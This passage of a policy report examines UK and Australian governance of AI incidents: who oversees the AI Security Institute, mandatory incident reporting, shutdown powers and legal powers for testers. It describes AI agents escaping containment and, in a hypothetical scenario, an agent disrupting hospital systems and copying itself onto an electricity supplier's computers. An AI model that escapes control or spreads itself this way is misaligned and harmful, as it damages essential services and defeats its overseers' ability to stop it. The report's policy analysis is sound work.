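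Ministers oversee AISI and answer to Parliament for it, but six days before AISI noticed the incidents, the government had announced that it was abolishing the institute's department and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI's new managers would have had to judge a highly technical failure within days of taking over. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the expertise to judge it, but is not fully independent because it helps AISI with its tests. The NCSC's August statement on such incidents did not mention AISI.

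ITPro's *Reports* noted in early August that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The office could also examine AISI if an agent had mishandled personal data, but it has no general duty to check whether AISI contains its agents safely. No independent body appears to have that duty.

Britain dealt with this conflict after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in 2007. The environment department, Defra, was both the regulator and a major customer of the government institute there, and an official review by Bill Callaghan recommended making the Health and Safety Executive the regulator instead. AI testing could benefit from a similar separation, because AISI has to take some risk when it runs models with weakened safeguards to find out what they can do. An outside inspector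 could decide how much risk a test justifies and check the containment before the test starts. But the inspector would need its own specialists, and many of the people with the right experience already work for AISI or the companies whose models it tests.

### A loss-of-control emergency in the UK

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent on a Saturday, and the agent disrupts the booking systems of several English hospitals and begins copying itself to computers at an electricity supplier. The table applies the five jobs to this emergency, using arrangements the government had made public by December 2026. Most of the middle column is inference.

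| Job | Who would probably do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | AISI | A right to obtain the model, which it may never have seen |
| Judging the threat | NCSC, with MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | A public remit for systems that act without human direction |
| Scoring the risk | Whoever holds the AI Risk Register | A known holder, and an entry in the National Security Risk Assessment |
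| Owning the risk | The health and energy departments, for their own services | A known owner for the agent itself |
| Responding | The same departments, the COBR Directorate and the National Agentic Security Unit | Published roles and powers for the new unit |

The lead-department rule would work fairly well for the effects. The health department would help the hospitals book patients on paper, and the energy department would try to protect the electricity supply. But both would be dealing with the same agent, and their needs could conflict. The hospitals would want their systems back quickly, while the electricity supplier might want those systems to stay disconnected until engineers were sure the agent had gone. The Cabinet Office would probably choose a lead department that afternoon, while the agent was still spreading.

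Someone would also have to get the company to shut the agent down. The government recently rejected a power to switch off an AI model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which argued that such a power would work only with international agreement. Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and might be able to use them against a data centre in Britain, but they would need the company or the US government to cooperate to turn off a computer in Texas. In the first few hours, an up-to-date list of telephone numbers might therefore be more useful than a new law.

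### The measures of 12 October

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that an attacker or an AI agent would breach Britain's own cyber defences, citing the Australian case. He announced work on several of the gaps. The NCSC and AISI would study how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu. The government would also examine how to identify and report "near miss incidents" and learn from them quickly, Eastern Eye reported. Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI.

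The announcement also covered two pilot schemes that had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also pointed out that any reporting duty might apply only to victims, meaning the operators of essential services. The Australian case supports her second point. Services Australia could not have reported a breach it did not know about, so a duty on victims would not have revealed it any sooner. Her objection applies less to the study of response procedures, which the government could finish and use without any new law.

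The Budget has since funded the National Agentic Security Unit to handle the response work. The duties on developers have progressed more slowly. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) is now responsible for the Bill, and the government has proposed 64 amendments to it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. None of the amendments the explainer describes would require AI developers to report incidents.

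The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, legal powers to obtain models, and powers to halt unsafe development. It also said ministers should define which harms are unacceptable, because this is a political decision that AI companies currently make for themselves. The government does not appear to have accepted the proposal for a bill.

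### A named owner or a central unit

The simplest remedy is to make one person accountable. In *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises large organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for both attackers' use of AI and the organisation's own. A government could likewise make a minister or senior official accountable for loss of control. That person would keep the scenario up to date, know whom to call at each developer, and lead the response until another department took over. An Australian official in this role could have done nothing before 10 September, but Services Australia could have called them the next day.

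Appointing an AI minister could lead everyone else to stop thinking about AI. A hospital's managers understand their own systems far better than the minister would, but they might assume that the minister was dealing with the problem. The government could limit this risk by making the minister responsible only for loss of control over AI and leaving AI-assisted attacks with the existing departments. But the two are hard to tell apart in the first hours of an emergency, when investigators may not know whether a criminal is directing the AI agent.

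A central unit could bring together the parts of a risk that different bodies own. Lord Birt has proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the UK's separate cyber regulators, partly because the current Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors. The office could recommend adding sectors as threats change. The government rejects a single regulator for now.

Britain's experience with central units is discouraging. The Central AI Risk Function could find an owner for a risk but had no known power to make that owner act, and in July 2026 the government abolished the department that ran it. A stronger unit would also need staff who understand hospitals, banks and water companies. It would have to hire them from the departments and regulators that already deal with those sectors, leaving those bodies less able to manage their share of the risk.

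### A duty to respond

Departments could be required to reply to AISI's serious findings. In England and Wales, when a coroner reports a danger that could cause more deaths, the recipient must already say within 56 days what it will do or why it will do nothing. Similarly, the department that owns the water risk would have to explain, at least in private, why an AISI result had not changed the risk's score. This rule would cost little and would not need any developer's consent.

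Requiring departments to answer AISI's findings could, however, make the findings worse. AISI is part of the government, so if every finding created work or embarrassment for another department, officials would have a reason to press for milder wording before AISI sent it. Departments could also learn to send polite replies that commit them to nothing. Letting AISI's directors decide alone which findings need an answer would reduce the pressure on them, and the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies could read the secret replies. Neither step would prevent empty replies, but the committee would see which departments kept sending them and could question those departments.

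### Mandatory incident reports

Mandatory reporting has the widest support of the five remedies. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome it, and the EU already requires developers to report incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard, and that a legal framework would set clear expectations.

A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident. If Australia had required reports within 48 hours, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did, but the 54 days before that would have been unaffected. Worse, a badly designed law could reward companies that don't look for incidents, because those that look hard find more to report. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review of past runs, and a less scrupulous competitor could skip such a review, save the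 money and have no incidents to report.

The Australian review recommends that the government explore legal protection for developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses. It also recommends considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The offence could discourage disclosure, because lawyers might advise a company to say as little as possible if its report could become evidence against it. Parliament could probably reconcile the two recommendations by protecting prompt reports and reserving the penalties for companies that conceal incidents or do not monitor their agents at all.

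Officials would also need to decide what counts as a near miss. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If every developer had to report every time an agent tried to access a system and was blocked, the office receiving the reports could easily miss a serious one.

### Legal powers for the institute

Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give AISI statutory powers. A right to demand access to models would help when a company refuses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It would be less useful against a developer that kept its models and business out of Britain, and it might put AISI in direct conflict with the White House.

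The main drawback of letting AISI fine companies or block releases would be less cooperation from developers. Developers now lend AISI models with the safeguards removed, and their engineers can discuss problems with AISI staff, who cannot punish them. If AISI had enforcement powers, lawyers would probably join those conversations. AISI would also be enforcing containment rules soon after its own agents had escaped containment.

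The Commons committee's proposal avoids part of this problem. A separate regulator would have the power to pause training or suspend a service, and AISI would supply technical evidence. Australia plans the same division, with its AI Safety Institute testing models and a regulator imposing penalties. Companies would still be careful about what they showed the testers, since the evidence could reach the regulator. A regulator also needs staff who can tell a serious incident from a trivial one. When Albanese announced his plans, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were, and the government had not yet said.
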